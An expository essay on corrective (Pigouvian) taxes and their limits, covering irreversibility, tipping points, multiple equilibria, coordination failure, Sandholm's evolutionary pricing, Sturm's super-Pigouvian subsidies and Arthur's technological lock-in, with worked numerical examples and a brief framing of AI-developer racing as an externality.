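# When corrective taxes cannot undo the harm: irreversibility, lock-in and equilibrium selection

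## How a corrective tax works and what it assumes

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who takes it. Factory smoke is the standard example. The owner pays for coal and labour, while the neighbours pay for the extra laundry the smoke causes. Because the owner does not pay for the laundry, the factory produces more than it would if the owner bore all the costs. A Pigouvian tax charges the owner for the harm that one more unit of the activity does to others.

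The idea of a corrective tax goes back to the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920. He described a person A who provides a paid service to B and incidentally harms others who cannot enforce compensation. Besides smoke, his examples included rabbits that overrun a neighbour's land from a game preserve, motor cars that wear out the roads, and the sale of alcohol, which makes extra policemen and prisons necessary. The injured people are not party to the contract between A and B, so no change to that contract helps them. The state can correct this with what Pigou called "bounties and taxes", and he saw the British duty on petrol as an incomplete example. He did not think such payments were always enough, and in towns he also wanted an authority with the power to limit building directly. Banzhaf (2020), in *A History of Pricing Pollution*, found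 that economists began to call such charges Pigouvian only around 1970.

Economists often describe competition among AI developers as the same kind of externality problem. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models laboratories that each gain from arriving earlier but bear only part of the danger their speed adds. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, in *Racing to Safety* (2026), argue that laboratories keep the rewards of powerful systems and spread the gravest risks over everyone else, and they look for a remedy in the tax code. The comparison with the factory is imperfect because a catastrophe would also harm the developers, which *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes in its model. But a developer who bears part of a loss can still ignore the rest. This suggests a tax, but leaves open whether one would work if the damage is not gradual.

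### A worked example

Suppose a factory town sells q units of a product a year. Buyers value the qth unit at 100 − q, so each unit is worth slightly less than the one before. Every unit costs 20 to make. The qth unit also does harm of q to the neighbours, which is close to zero at first and rises as pollution builds up. All three figures are marginal, meaning they describe the effect of one more unit at the current level of output.

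Without a tax, producers sell until the next buyer would pay only the production cost. This happens where 100 − q = 20, at an output of 80. That output is an equilibrium, a state in which no actor gains by changing course alone, because an 81st unit would sell for less than it costs and withholding the 79th would mean losing a profitable sale. But the 80th unit, which its buyer values at no more than its production cost, does harm of 80 to the neighbours. Once the harm is counted, another unit is worth making only while 100 − q exceeds 20 + q, so the best output is 40.

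A tax of 40 per unit produces that result. It raises the producer's cost to 60, which is what buyers will pay for the 40th unit. The tax equals the harm from the last unit at the best output, which is half the harm from the last unit before the tax. A tax equal to that earlier harm of 80 would raise the cost of a unit to 100 and stop production altogether. Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, illustrated the same point with a factory that does 50 cents of damage per unit today but would do 20 cents after installing smoke controls and making other sensible adjustments, so the right tax is 20 cents.

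The gain from the correct tax is the loss avoided on units that are no longer made. For each unit between the 40th and the 80th, cost and harm together exceed the value to the buyer by 2q − 80. This excess rises from 0 to 80 across those 40 units, so the avoided loss is the area of a triangle, ½ × 40 × 80 = 1,600 a year. The yearly totals give the same answer. Society's net benefit is 80q − q², which is zero at an output of 80, where private gains and harm both equal 3,200, and 1,600 at an output of 40.

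At the best output, the remaining smoke still does the neighbours 800 of harm a year. The tax raises 1,600, because every unit is taxed at a rate equal to the harm from the last one. The neighbours may receive none of this money. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) points out that tax revenue goes to the people harmed only if a legislature sends it there.

### Correcting a wrong rate

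A real regulator does not know these curves. Suppose she starts with a tax of 10. Output settles at 70, and her inspectors find that the last unit does harm of 70, so she raises the tax to 70 to match. Output then drops to 10, as does the measured harm from the last unit. If she keeps resetting the tax to match the measured harm, it will swing between 10 and 70 forever. Baumol and Oates warned in general terms that a tax that follows the latest measured damage may never settle at the right level.

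A more patient regulator moves the tax only a quarter of the way towards the measured harm each year.

| Year | Tax | Output, and harm of the last unit | Loss compared with the best output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 70 | 900 |
| 2 | 25 | 55 | 225 |
| 3 | 32.5 | 47.5 | 56.25 |
| 4 | 36.25 | 43.75 | 14.06 |

The distance from 40 halves every year, and the loss falls by three quarters. More generally, if she closes a fraction k of the gap each year, the distance from 40 is multiplied by 1 − 2k. The process settles for any k between 0 and 1, and at k = 1 it swings forever.

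To decide whether to raise or lower the tax, the regulator needs to know only its current rate and the current harm from one more unit. The last buyer values a unit at its production cost plus the tax, so society's net gain from one more unit is the tax minus the harm. If the harm is larger than the tax, output is too high and the tax should rise. The total loss from all the years of wrong rates is 1,200, less than the loss from a single year without any tax.

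Few authorities can put a money value on harm even this well, so Baumol and Oates proposed that the authority instead pick a standard, such as a minimum oxygen content for a river, and raise the charge until the river meets it. They admitted that the standard is somewhat arbitrary, but the charge achieves it at the lowest total cost, because each firm cuts its waste until a further cut would cost more than paying the charge.

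Singapore prices its roads in much this way. According to the Ministry of Transport's *Reviewing Implementation of Increase in ERP Rates* (2026), officials review the charges every quarter based on traffic. The Land Transport Authority's *Revised ERP Rates from 23 March 2026* (2026) gives the target speeds as 45 to 65 km/h on expressways and 20 to 30 km/h on arterial roads. Drivers had paid nothing to enter the Orchard shopping district since April 2020. According to the authority's *Revised ERP Rates from 7 September 2026* (2026), speeds there stayed below target from October 2025, and a weekday charge of one Singapore dollar returned in September 2026. AsiaOne's *ERP rates to go up at 2 expressways from Jan 4* (2026) reports both increases of a dollar on two expressways from January 2027 and temporary cuts at twelve locations over the December school holidays. Orchard's drivers lost time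 during the eleven months of delay, but congestion in one year does not slow traffic in the next.

### Four assumptions

Step-by-step correction succeeds in the factory town because of features that the example takes for granted.

First, net benefit has a single peak. It rises until output reaches 40 and then falls, so a regulator who keeps making changes that increase net benefit must reach the maximum. Pigou knew that an economy may instead have several peaks, each better than any arrangement near it. This may happen if an industry becomes more productive as it grows, or if people acquire a taste for a product by using it. He compared the peaks to hilltops, of which only one is the highest, and suggested that a temporary bounty might "jerk" industry from a lower hill to the highest one. Economists call this kind of shape a nonconvexity.

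Sandholm (2005), in *Pigouvian Pricing and Stochastic Evolutionary Implementation*, states a condition under which a price that follows current harm leads people, as they adjust their behaviour, to one efficient equilibrium from any starting point. The total payoff from externalities must be concave, which means that its graph never bends upwards. Traffic congestion can plausibly meet this condition, but the condition usually fails where people benefit from making the same choice as others.

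The regulator must also be able to measure the harm in time. In the example, she knows the harm of the 70th unit as soon as the factories make it. Baumol and Oates considered measurement the main weakness of Pigou's remedy, more serious than the technical objections of other theorists. Pollution affects many people, much of the damage to health or scenery has no market price, and the tax must be based on the harm in an ideal state that nobody has yet observed. Authorities often tax a measurable stand-in instead, and Faivre and Cen note that a poor stand-in leaves some harm untaxed or discourages useful activity. Delay makes measurement harder. If this year's smoke causes illness ten years from now, the regulator sets ten annual rates before she learns anything about the harm from the first year's smoke.

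Setting the tax by trial and error also assumes that she can repair a mistake later, so each trial must leave things in a state from which another can start. When she raises the tax from 10 to 25, output falls and the air clears. The first year cost 900 but did no lasting damage. If the smoke had killed an old orchard that year, the correct rate would still protect whatever was left, but the orchard's value would be lost in every later year.

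Finally, whoever owes the charge must be within the government's reach and able to pay. Faivre and Cen describe firms that restructure or move their operations abroad to escape a tax, which is easiest when the activity is mobile or intangible. Ability to pay matters most when the harm is rare and very large. Suppose a firm with assets of 10 million has a 1% chance each year of causing 10 billion in damage. The expected harm is 100 million a year, ten times the firm's assets. A tax that charged this sum ex ante, before any harm occurred, would close the firm, which is the right result unless its work is worth more than 100 million a year. A court acting ex post, after the harm occurred, could collect at most 10 million. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof because it cannot pay for the harm it may cause. The threat of a lawsuit therefore does not fully deter it.

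### Several equilibria, lock-in, tipping and irreversibility

Each of these four can occur without the others, though discussions of lasting harm often conflate them. The distinction matters because they do not all violate the same assumption. All four can occur even when the payer is solvent and within reach.

Suppose everyone in an office saves documents in an old file format. They would all be better off with a newer one if their colleagues used it too, but a person who switches alone can no longer exchange files. Both formats are equilibria, which violates the assumption of a single peak. Sandholm gives a similar example with word-processing formats. The situation is neither permanent nor expensive to change. If the new format is free, the whole office could agree to switch in a ten-minute meeting. Equilibrium selection means whatever determines which format the office ends up with, and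 that may just be the habit of the first person hired.

Lock-in is a state that persists because leaving it is costly, needs coordination or is impossible. A household that bought an oil boiler last year is locked in by cost, regardless of what other people choose. It might choose a heat pump if it were starting afresh, but it has already paid for the boiler and will probably keep it for many years. A fuel tax that reaches the right level one year late will influence the next buyer but have much less effect on this household, so the assumption of later repair fails. It fails only if the household will not pay for a replacement, which would end the lock-in immediately. Persistence does not prove waste, because, as Pigou observed, where moving resources is costly, the existing arrangement can be the best one available from the present starting point, even if a different one would have been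 better without those costs.

A tipping point is a level beyond which a small push moves a system to a different state. Passengers in a canoe, for example, can lean a little further and sit back again many times without harm, but at some angle one more small movement rolls the boat over. The assumption of timely measurement fails here, because a charge equal to the harm observed so far would stay at zero until the canoe capsized, however carefully somebody collected the data. The passengers can right the canoe afterwards, but this takes far more work than sitting up straight would have.

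Strict irreversibility means that no later action can restore the earlier state at an acceptable cost. Burning the only prints of a family's photographs is irreversible, but it involves no threshold, because the prints can be burned one at a time and each loss is much like the one before. A charge for each print, set correctly in advance, could therefore work as well as the tax on smoke. But the assumption of later repair fails completely, because if the charge is too low this year, raising it next year protects only the photographs that are left.

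## Several equilibria: why a correct tax can leave the worse one in place

The factory town had one best output, so a regulator who kept making small improvements was bound to approach it. When net benefit has two peaks, small improvements take her up whichever slope she starts on. She may charge the right tax for her position every year and never learn that a much better position exists.

Pigou had in mind industries that become more productive as they grow. In 1972 William Baumol and David Bradford argued that pollution and other harms can also create several peaks if they are strong enough. Baumol and Oates (2012), in *Detrimental externalities and nonconvexities in the production set*, a chapter of their book on environmental policy, warn that society may then have to choose among many local peaks. In their account, a tax cannot remove the extra peaks because it changes what firms choose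 to do, not what technology allows them to do. The tax may even steer firms away from the best outcome.

### A factory and a laundry

Harm can create a second peak because a victim's losses are limited. Suppose a factory earns 3 per unit and can make up to 10 units. A laundry next door earns 20 in clean air and loses 4 for every unit the factory makes. At five units the laundry earns nothing and closes, so more smoke cannot hurt it.

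| Factory output | Factory earns | Laundry earns | Total | Harm from one more unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 8 | 24 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| 10 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

Each of the first five units adds 3 and destroys 4, so the total falls from 20 to 15. Each further unit adds 3 and destroys nothing, so the total then rises to 30 at full capacity. The total is therefore higher when the factory is idle or at full capacity than at nearby levels of output.

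A tax equal to marginal harm keeps the factory idle or keeps it making ten units, depending on where it starts. If it is idle, the next unit would do harm of 4, so the tax is 4 and the factory, which would earn only 3, stays idle. If it is making ten units, the last of them does no harm, so the tax is zero and the factory keeps making ten. The regulator has applied Pigou's rule correctly in both cases, and when she makes her usual comparison of the tax with the harm from one more unit, she finds no reason to change the rate. If the factory was idle at the start, the town loses 10 a year for as long as the correct tax lasts.

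In this town the smoky outcome is better, and an untaxed factory would have reached it on its own. The ranking reverses if the laundry instead earns 40 in clean air and loses 8 per unit, so that it still closes at five units. The total is then 40 with the factory idle and 30 with it busy. But an inspector who visits the busy factory still finds a closed laundry and a last unit that harms nobody, so she again sets the tax at zero.

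She can also go wrong if she measures the harm while the factory is idle. A laundry that earns 40 in clean air and loses 4 per unit would report the same harm from the first unit as the original laundry. But it would stay open until the tenth unit, and the best output would be zero. She therefore cannot learn which peak is higher from the harm of one more unit, however precisely she measures it. She has to compare the 30 that the factory could earn with everything the laundry would lose.

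The regulator could build that comparison into the tax by charging 4 on each of the first five units and nothing on the rest. The factory would then pay 20, earn 30 and open at full capacity. In the town where the laundry loses 8 per unit, the factory would owe 40 under the same method and stay shut. Both outcomes are right, but the regulator must know what the laundry would lose at levels of smoke that nobody has produced. The method also helps only if one owner can go from no output to ten units in a single decision.

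### The harm or the market

Economists disagree about whether harm causes this problem. The dispute began in 1972, when David Starrett examined Kenneth Arrow's proposal to treat each external effect as a commodity with its own price. In the town, the factory would buy permission from the laundry for each unit of smoke, but no price would make the amount the laundry wants to sell equal the amount the factory wants to buy. At any price above zero, the laundry does best by closing and selling permission for unlimited smoke, because it can never lose more than 20. At a price of zero, the laundry sells none, while the factory wants permission for ten units.

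Boyd and Conley (1997), in *Fundamental nonconvexities in Arrovian markets and a Coasian solution*, agree that such markets fail but blame the way Arrow's scheme sets them up. In their model, which specifies who owns which rights, the nonconvexity is no longer fundamental and market equilibria are efficient. Smith and Conley (2004), in *Existence and Efficiency of a Price-Taking Equilibrium in an Economy*, extend the model to firms that suffer from externalities, as the laundry does. Papandreou (2000), in *Externality, Convexity and Institutions*, goes further and denies that harm has any special connection with nonconvexity. He traces Baumol and Bradford's result to how they define a more intense harm, and argues that the same kind of definition would make even ordinary production nonconvex.

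The rules of the market make a large difference in the example. Suppose the law creates ten smoke permits and gives them all to the original laundry. At a price of 2.50, the laundry can earn 25 by selling all ten and closing, compared with 20 by staying open. The factory pays 25 and earns 30, so both sides accept. The laundry that earns 40 and loses 8 per unit would want at least 4 for each permit, but the factory would pay at most 3, so they don't trade. Both towns reach their best outcome. The limit on permits removes the laundry's incentive to sell an infinite number, and the laundry weighs its whole business against the price of all ten.

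This is a good defence of well-designed property rights, but it does not extend to Pigou's tax, because a regulator who sets the tax by the harm from the next unit never makes the comparison that the laundry makes when it sells the permits. Murty (2010), in *Externalities and fundamental nonconvexities*, reconciles the two sides by separating harmful things that people produce from those they do not. She finds that nonconvexity remains for the first kind, which includes pollution, so an equilibrium with Pigouvian taxes may be inefficient. Her remedy combines prices with quantity signals and a requirement of unanimous agreement.

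### Coordination failure

The factory could instead be ten small ones, each with its own owner and a capacity of one unit. If all ten are idle, the first to open would earn 3 and owe 4 in tax. If all ten are running, each one's marginal harm is zero, so it pays no tax and keeps the 3 it earns. No idle owner gains by opening alone, so staying idle is an equilibrium, even though all ten would gain by opening together. Economists call this a coordination failure.

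Coordination failures arise most easily where people benefit from one another's choices. *How to Fix a Coordination Failure* (Sturm, 2023) illustrates this with two households that each choose between traditional and industrial work. A traditional worker always produces 1.2, while each industrial worker produces an amount equal to the number of industrial workers. If both households stay in traditional work, total output is 2.4. If only one moves to industrial work, it produces 1 and the other produces 1.2, for a total of 2.2. If both move, each produces 2, for a total of 4.

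The external effect here is a benefit, so Pigou's rule calls for a subsidy. It pays industrial workers for what a little more industrial labour would add to the productivity of everyone in the industry. When both households work in industry, each receives a subsidy of 2 on top of the 2 it produces, and neither would leave for 1.2. When neither household works in industry, nobody is there to benefit from higher productivity, so the subsidy is zero. The industrial wage is also zero, so both households stay where they are. Output remains at 2.4 when it could be 4, even though the government has again followed the rule.

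The wage is zero partly because the model assumes that households take wages as given and ignore their own effect on productivity. A household that allowed for this effect would expect to produce 1 in industry, still less than 1.2, so moving would be worthwhile only if the other household followed. Once one household has moved, a move by the other raises output from 2.2 to 4, but the marginal subsidy does not reward anyone for making that second move attractive.

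The result does not depend on these particular numbers. Sturm proves, under fairly standard assumptions, that a Pigouvian equilibrium can support every outcome that no small change would improve. These always include the best outcome, but in a nonconvex economy they also include outcomes that are worse for everyone. Which one occurs depends on what people expect each other to do. The office with the old file format could agree to switch in a short meeting, but the workers of a whole country cannot coordinate that way.

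### Charging for current effects

Textbook Pigouvian pricing fixes the charge at the harm people would do in the efficient state. This makes the efficient state an equilibrium, but people may never get there from where they are now. In three papers, William Sandholm studied an authority that instead charges everyone for the harm they currently do and adjusts the charge as behaviour changes.

Sandholm's first setting, in *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing*, was a road network whose authority knows how traffic slows each street but not how much any driver values a trip. The authority sets each street's toll according to the number of cars on it. With these tolls, the efficient pattern of driving is the only equilibrium. Traffic approaches it from any starting point as long as drivers drift, on average, towards choices that currently suit them better. They need not foresee what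 others will do. Once traffic has settled, the authority can freeze the tolls, and drivers will return to the same pattern after a disturbance.

This works because the toll charges each driver for his effect on everyone else. When a driver switches routes, his own payoff, including the toll, changes by the same amount as the total payoff of all drivers, so any switch that benefits him also benefits the drivers as a group. Game theorists call this a potential game because a single quantity, here the total payoff, rises whenever any player improves his own position. The toll does not swing endlessly as the factory town's tax did, because drivers adjust gradually and the toll moves with them.

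If behaviour always moves towards a higher total payoff, it will reach the maximum when there is only one peak, which the concavity condition ensures. Let *x*ᵢ be the share of people who choose option *i*, and let *F*ᵢ(*x*) be the part of that option's payoff that depends on what everyone is choosing. Sandholm (2004), in *Negative Externalities and Evolutionary Implementation*, requires the sum of *x*ᵢ*F*ᵢ(*x*) over all the options to be a concave function of *x*. Personal tastes enter the total payoff linearly and so cannot create another peak, which means the authority does not need to know them. The condition is sufficient but not strictly necessary, because anything else that ensured a single equilibrium would also work.

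Roads usually meet the condition because each extra car causes more delay than the one before. But Fujishima (2025), in *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum*, found that roads can fail it if drivers differ in how much they value time. In his example, two identical roads join home and work, and half the drivers value their time three times as highly as the rest. The best arrangement keeps one road less crowded and reserves it for drivers in the group that values time more. Either road can be the reserved one, so there are two equally good optima. An even mixture of both groups on both roads lies between these optima, and its total cost of delay is about 4% higher. Charges for current harm might leave traffic at this mixture, even if the authority could see which drivers were on which road.

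The failure in that example is narrow, because traffic settles at the even mixture only from special starting points and a small disturbance would dislodge it. Fujishima also proposes a remedy, in which the authority chooses one of the two optima and sets tolls as if each road already carried the mix of drivers it would have at that optimum. He proves that traffic then reaches the chosen optimum from any starting point, at least with two groups of drivers and two separate roads. However, the authority must know how the drivers value their time and must decide for itself which optimum to aim for.

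The condition fails much more seriously where people benefit from making the same choice. If the two-household economy grows to a village of a hundred households, a traditional worker still produces 1.2. An industrial worker produces twice the share of households in industry, so each worker produces 2 if everyone moves to industry.

| Households in industry | Output of the village | Industrial wage without subsidy | Industrial wage with subsidy for current effects |
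|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 102 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 60 | 120 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 200 | 2 | 4 |

The first household to move into industry lowers the village's output by 1.18, but each later move adds more than the one before, and the hundredth raises output by 2.78. Without a subsidy, industry pays better than traditional work only once more than 60 households are in it. A subsidy for current effects halves that threshold to 30. But a village that starts with zero or twenty households in industry still ends up in traditional work, and loses 80 a year compared with the best outcome.

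### Escaping by mistake

In *Pigouvian Pricing and Stochastic Evolutionary Implementation*, Sandholm drops the concavity condition and assumes that people sometimes make mistakes. One person at a time reconsiders, choosing each option *a* with a probability proportional to *e*^(π(*a*)/η), where π(*a*) is the payoff that person would get from *a* and η measures the noise. Mistakes that lower a person's payoff more are less likely, and as η shrinks towards zero, people almost always choose what is best for them at that moment. The charge still equals the current effect on others.

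Mistakes occasionally carry the group downhill, so it can cross from one peak to another. A theorem by the economist Lawrence Blume gives the long-run share of time that the group spends in each state of a potential game. With charges for current effects, this share is proportional to *e* raised to the power *U*/η, where *U* is the total payoff in that state before taxes and subsidies. When the noise η is small, the group spends nearly all its time on the highest peak, whichever peak it started on. Game theorists call a state stochastically stable if its share of the time stays above zero as the noise vanishes.

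For the two households, *U* is 4 when both are in industry and 2.4 when neither is. With η at 0.2, they spend about 3,000 (*e*⁸) times as long both in industry as both in traditional work. They leave traditional work easily because it takes only one mistake. A household that moves to industry alone gives up 0.2, and at this level of noise it does so about 27% of the time. The other household then has a strong reason to follow.

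Without the subsidy, mistakes could favour the wrong outcome. About 60 households would have to enter industry by mistake for the village to escape the trap, but only about 40 would have to leave industry by mistake for it to fall back in. With the subsidy, about 30 mistakes are enough to escape and about 70 are needed to return. By changing the marginal price, the subsidy therefore influences which equilibrium prevails in the long run, even though it cannot move a village whose members make no mistakes.

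Sandholm himself doubted how useful this is in a large population, because the expected time before people leave a bad equilibrium can grow exponentially with their number. Suppose, in a simplified version of the village, that each household has a one-in-ten chance of being in industry by mistake on any given day, independently of the others and of the day before. In a village of ten, at least three households must be in industry at once before others want to join. This happens on about 7% of days, so the average wait is two weeks. In a village of a hundred, at least thirty must be in industry at once. The chance of that on any given day is about one in 40 million, so the average wait is roughly 110,000 years.

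Less noise makes the good state more reliable in the long run but lengthens the wait to reach it. For the two households, halving the noise parameter η to 0.1 raises the ratio of time in the good state to time in the bad one from about 3,000 to almost 9 million. It also lowers the chance of the mistake that starts their escape from the bad state, from 27% to 12%.

The wait may be much shorter if people interact mainly with their neighbours. If a household's productivity depended only on a few nearby households, some of them could move into industry by mistake and make it attractive to the next street, whose move would then attract the street beyond. Game theorists have shown that new behaviour can spread quickly in this way, and Blume's theorem still holds with local interaction. Sandholm hoped to adapt his charges to such settings but left the proof for later work. Local spread would help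 most with local customs and least with a choice whose value depends on the total number of users.

### Paying for influence

Sturm proposes a "super-Pigouvian" subsidy that removes the need to wait for mistakes. It pays a household for its direct effect on output and for how its action changes what others do later. In the two-household example, A chooses before B, and the government can make B's pay depend on what A did.

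B's pay has to reflect what its choice adds to output. If A has stayed in traditional work, output is 2.4 if B stays too and 2.2 if B moves. So the government offers B 1.2 for traditional work and 1 for industrial, and B stays. If A has moved, output is 2.2 if B stays and 4 if B moves. The government then offers B 3 for industrial work, which is the traditional wage of 1.2 plus the 1.8 that moving adds to output, and B moves.

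The government sets A's pay to account for B's response. Output will be 2.4 if A stays, because B will stay too, and 4 if A moves, because B will follow. The difference is 1.6, so the government offers A 1.2 for traditional work and 2.8 for industry, and A moves. If the government had subsidized only A's direct effect, on the assumption that B would stay put, it would have offered A a wage of only 1, and both households would have remained in the trap.

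The two households receive 5.8 between them, although output is only 4. The government recovers the extra 1.8 through lump-sum taxes, which do not depend on where anyone works. The households take these taxes as given, so the taxes do not change their incentives.

Sturm proves that every equilibrium under this policy is Pareto efficient, meaning nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off. The proof works backwards from whoever acts last, who gains exactly what society gains and so chooses rightly in any situation. Whoever acts just before can rely on this, faces the same match between private and social gain, and also chooses rightly, and so on back to the start. The policy must therefore set the right incentives even after choices that nobody is expected to make. If the government promised B a wage of 3 only in an economy that was already industrialising, A could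 not count on B to follow. A further theorem shows that any efficient plan can be an equilibrium under the policy, so such equilibria do exist.

The result depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that only one household acts at a time, which rules out coordination failures between households that choose simultaneously. Sturm considers this harmless where each actor is small, as with workers who change sectors, but less so where a few large firms decide at the same time. The second is that households have accurate expectations, including about what would happen after a departure from the expected path. With only two far-sighted households, taking turns might be enough without any subsidy, since A could foresee that B would follow and that both would then produce 2. The policy is more useful in a large economy, where no household thinks its own choice will influence anyone, because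 it gives households the incentive they would have if they were aware of their influence.

Sturm's theorem is stronger than Sandholm's long-run result in one respect, because Sturm's policy makes the whole path efficient, including the transition. Sandholm shows that people will eventually spend nearly all their time in the best state, but the loss before then may be enormous. However, Sturm's policy requires people to have much more foresight than in Sandholm's model, where they respond only to current payoffs.

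The government needs to know how much households would pay for each other's actions, once they take all the later consequences into account, but it does not need to know the efficient outcome. Sturm suggests that researchers could estimate how one firm's or worker's move affects the choices of others, while households say what the resulting changes are worth to them. He compares this with a carbon tax, for which scientists estimate the damage from emissions and officials put a price on it. The division of labour is similar, but a carbon tax requires an estimate of what one more ton of emissions does to the climate. This policy requires an estimate of how people would react to events that have not happened, which may be harder to get.

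### South Korea's industrial drive

Sturm built a larger model around South Korea's drive to expand its heavy and chemical industries between 1973 and 1979, to see how much the policy might be worth. The government supported these industries with cheap loans and exemptions from tariffs and other trade restrictions. In the model, each firm decides whether to pay a fixed cost for a more productive technology. Firms buy materials from each other, so one firm's investment can make another's more profitable. Sturm chose the main parameters to match Nathan Lane's estimates of how the drive affected output, employment and investment.

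The model has more than one equilibrium under Pigouvian subsidies. In the most optimistic one, every firm adopts the new technology as soon as it can. In the most pessimistic one, an economy that starts with few adopters very probably stays with the old technology, because firms do not expect others to invest. There, the rest follow only once about 12% of firms have adopted. The optimistic equilibrium is the efficient one in this calibration, and the super-Pigouvian policy selects it.

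The gain over the worst Pigouvian equilibrium is equivalent to a permanent increase of about 2% in the value added of the heavy and chemical industries. The figure is small because the new technology costs nearly as much as it adds to production. A coordination failure can therefore change an industry completely but reduce welfare only modestly. Where the better equilibrium costs little to reach, as with a free file format, staying in the worse one could cause a much larger loss relative to what is at stake.

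The calibration shows that such a trap is possible, but it is weaker evidence that South Korea was in one. Sturm chose the values of two parameters, which govern how much productivity fluctuates and how quickly it returns to normal, to illustrate multiple equilibria. Large and lasting fluctuations can leave only one equilibrium, because productivity would sometimes be so high or so low that a firm's best choice no longer depended on what other firms did. The model also leaves out productivity growth that would have occurred anyway, and the exercise does not estimate how well the government's actual subsidies worked.

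If the economy is stuck in the pessimistic equilibrium, the super-Pigouvian subsidy is almost the same as the Pigouvian one except in a narrow band around the 12% threshold. In that band, one more adopter can lead the whole sector to industrialise, and the subsidy peaks at about five times the fixed cost of production. Sturm cautions that a government may be unable to commit to such large payments and may not know exactly where the band is.

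Both difficulties are less serious than they first appear. A subsidy that covered the extra cost of the new technology would persuade firms to invest, so the government could cap its payments far below the peak. It could also spread them over a wider range of adoption levels, though this would attract a few firms that should not invest. If firms believe the promise, they invest and the government pays only ordinary Pigouvian subsidies. The policy therefore depends mainly on whether the promise is credible, since a firm that invests early bears the loss if the government breaks it.

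Sturm also proves that where people can do slightly more or slightly less of something, any taxes that sustain an efficient outcome must still give them essentially the same incentives there as Pigouvian taxes. When the choice is all-or-nothing, the incentives need not match so closely. Once all hundred households in the village are in industry, the unsubsidised wage of 2 is enough to keep them there. But Pigouvian taxes can keep people in a bad equilibrium as well as in a good one, so something else has to determine where they end up. In these models it may be a long run of mistakes, an authority that picks the destination, or a credible promise to reward those who move early. Without any of these, the outcome may depend on who happens to arrive first, as in the economist Brian Arthur's model of competing technologies.

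## Increasing returns and technological lock-in

Increasing returns means that an option becomes more attractive the more people have already chosen it. In the nineteenth century, Alfred Marshall saw that if competing firms' costs fall as they grow, the firm that gets a good start will win, but he could not say which firm that would be. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) treated the good start as a matter of chance and worked out how chance events accumulate.

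### Two technologies and two types of adopter

In the model, many people own an outdated machine. Each machine wears out at an unpredictable time, and its owner must immediately replace it with technology A or technology B and keep the new one. The payoff from a technology depends on how many people have already chosen it, because engineers learn from earlier users and improve the design. Buyers do not benefit from later improvements, so they have no reason to guess what others will do next. Nobody owns the rights to either technology, so nobody promotes it or cuts its price to attract users.

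Half of the adopters are R-types and half are S-types. If both technologies had equally many users, R-types would prefer A and S-types would prefer B. An outside observer knows all the tastes and payoffs but not the order in which people will arrive, so he gives the next adopter an equal chance of being either type.

Suppose *m* people have chosen A so far and *n* have chosen B. An S-type gets *a* + *sm* from A and *b* + *sn* from B, where *b* is larger than *a* and *s* is the gain from each past adoption. He prefers A once its lead, *m* − *n*, exceeds (*b* − *a*)/*s*, which is the strength of his initial preference for B divided by the gain from each past adoption. If he initially prefers B by 10 and each adoption adds 1, he is indifferent when A leads by 10. The same calculation gives the size of B's lead beyond which R-types prefer B.

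Suppose both preferences are 10 and anyone who is indifferent joins the majority. While neither technology leads by 10, R-types choose A and S-types choose B, so A's lead goes up or down by one at random with each arrival. On average, it takes 100 adoptions for one technology to get 10 ahead. From then on, both types choose the leader and every adoption widens the gap, which makes a lead of 10 an absorbing barrier.

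Each technology wins half the time in this example. If R-types preferred A by 30, B would need a lead of 30 to win, while A would still need only 10. A would then win three-quarters of the time, so tastes affect the odds but do not determine the winner.

This lock-in requires increasing returns. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as it spreads, because builders use the best dam sites first. If both technologies were like that, adopters of both types would choose the one that was behind whenever the other had a large lead, and each technology would end up with close to half the adopters, whatever order they arrived in.

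### Four properties

Arthur defined four properties that a market can lack when returns increase. One is predictability, which means that an observer can make increasingly accurate forecasts of market shares. Under increasing returns, the observer can forecast that one technology will take the whole market, but not which one.

The result also depends on small events, which Arthur defined as anything outside the observer's knowledge. In the model, the small event is the order in which machines wear out. The same people with the same payoffs can end up with different technologies if their machines wear out in a different order. This is path dependence, where the outcome depends on the order of earlier events and not only on present conditions.

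Arthur called a market flexible if a lasting change in one technology's payoff, however small and whenever it is made, can still alter someone's later choice. A locked-in market is inflexible because once technology A is far ahead, a slightly better payoff from technology B attracts nobody.

Finally, the outcome may be inefficient, because adopters may pass over a technology that would have given them higher returns. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) illustrates this with an example in which all adopters are alike and B improves faster than A. The example with two types does not show inefficiency, because A and B are equally good overall and half of the adopters are disappointed whichever wins.

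| Earlier adoptions of the technology | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 7 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 60 | 16 | 22 |
| 90 | 19 | 31 |

The first adopter chooses A because it pays 10 and B pays 4. That choice makes A slightly better for the second adopter while B still pays 4, so everyone chooses A, and chance plays no part. A hundred adopters receive about 1,500 in total, although they would have received about 1,900 if they had all chosen B. But the first thirty would have done worse with B, so they would have had to make a sacrifice for later adopters.

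Arthur's lock-in differs from the office with the old file format because of that sacrifice. The office workers could all gain at once by agreeing to switch, whereas adopters in Arthur's model benefit only from people who chose before them. An agreement among the next thirty adopters would therefore not compensate them for their sacrifice.

### The cost of escape

Suppose A leads by 50 in the market with two types. Apart from the lead, an S-type prefers B by 10, but the lead is worth 50 to him, so A is worth 40 more to him overall. A subsidy of up to 40 for choosing B changes no one's choice, and anything above 40 makes him choose B. At a lead of 500, the subsidy must exceed 490. An equal tax on A would work just as well, because every adopter must choose either A or B.

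A subsidy for B that wins back the S-types restores competition but usually does not reverse A's lead. Suppose the government introduces a fixed subsidy of 41 when the lead is 50. S-types will go back to choosing A if the lead reaches 51, while R-types will start choosing B only if it falls to 30. The lead starts one step from the upper limit and twenty from the lower one, so A recaptures the market 20 times in 21. To attract both types immediately, the subsidy must exceed 60, because it must also outweigh the R-types' preference for A.

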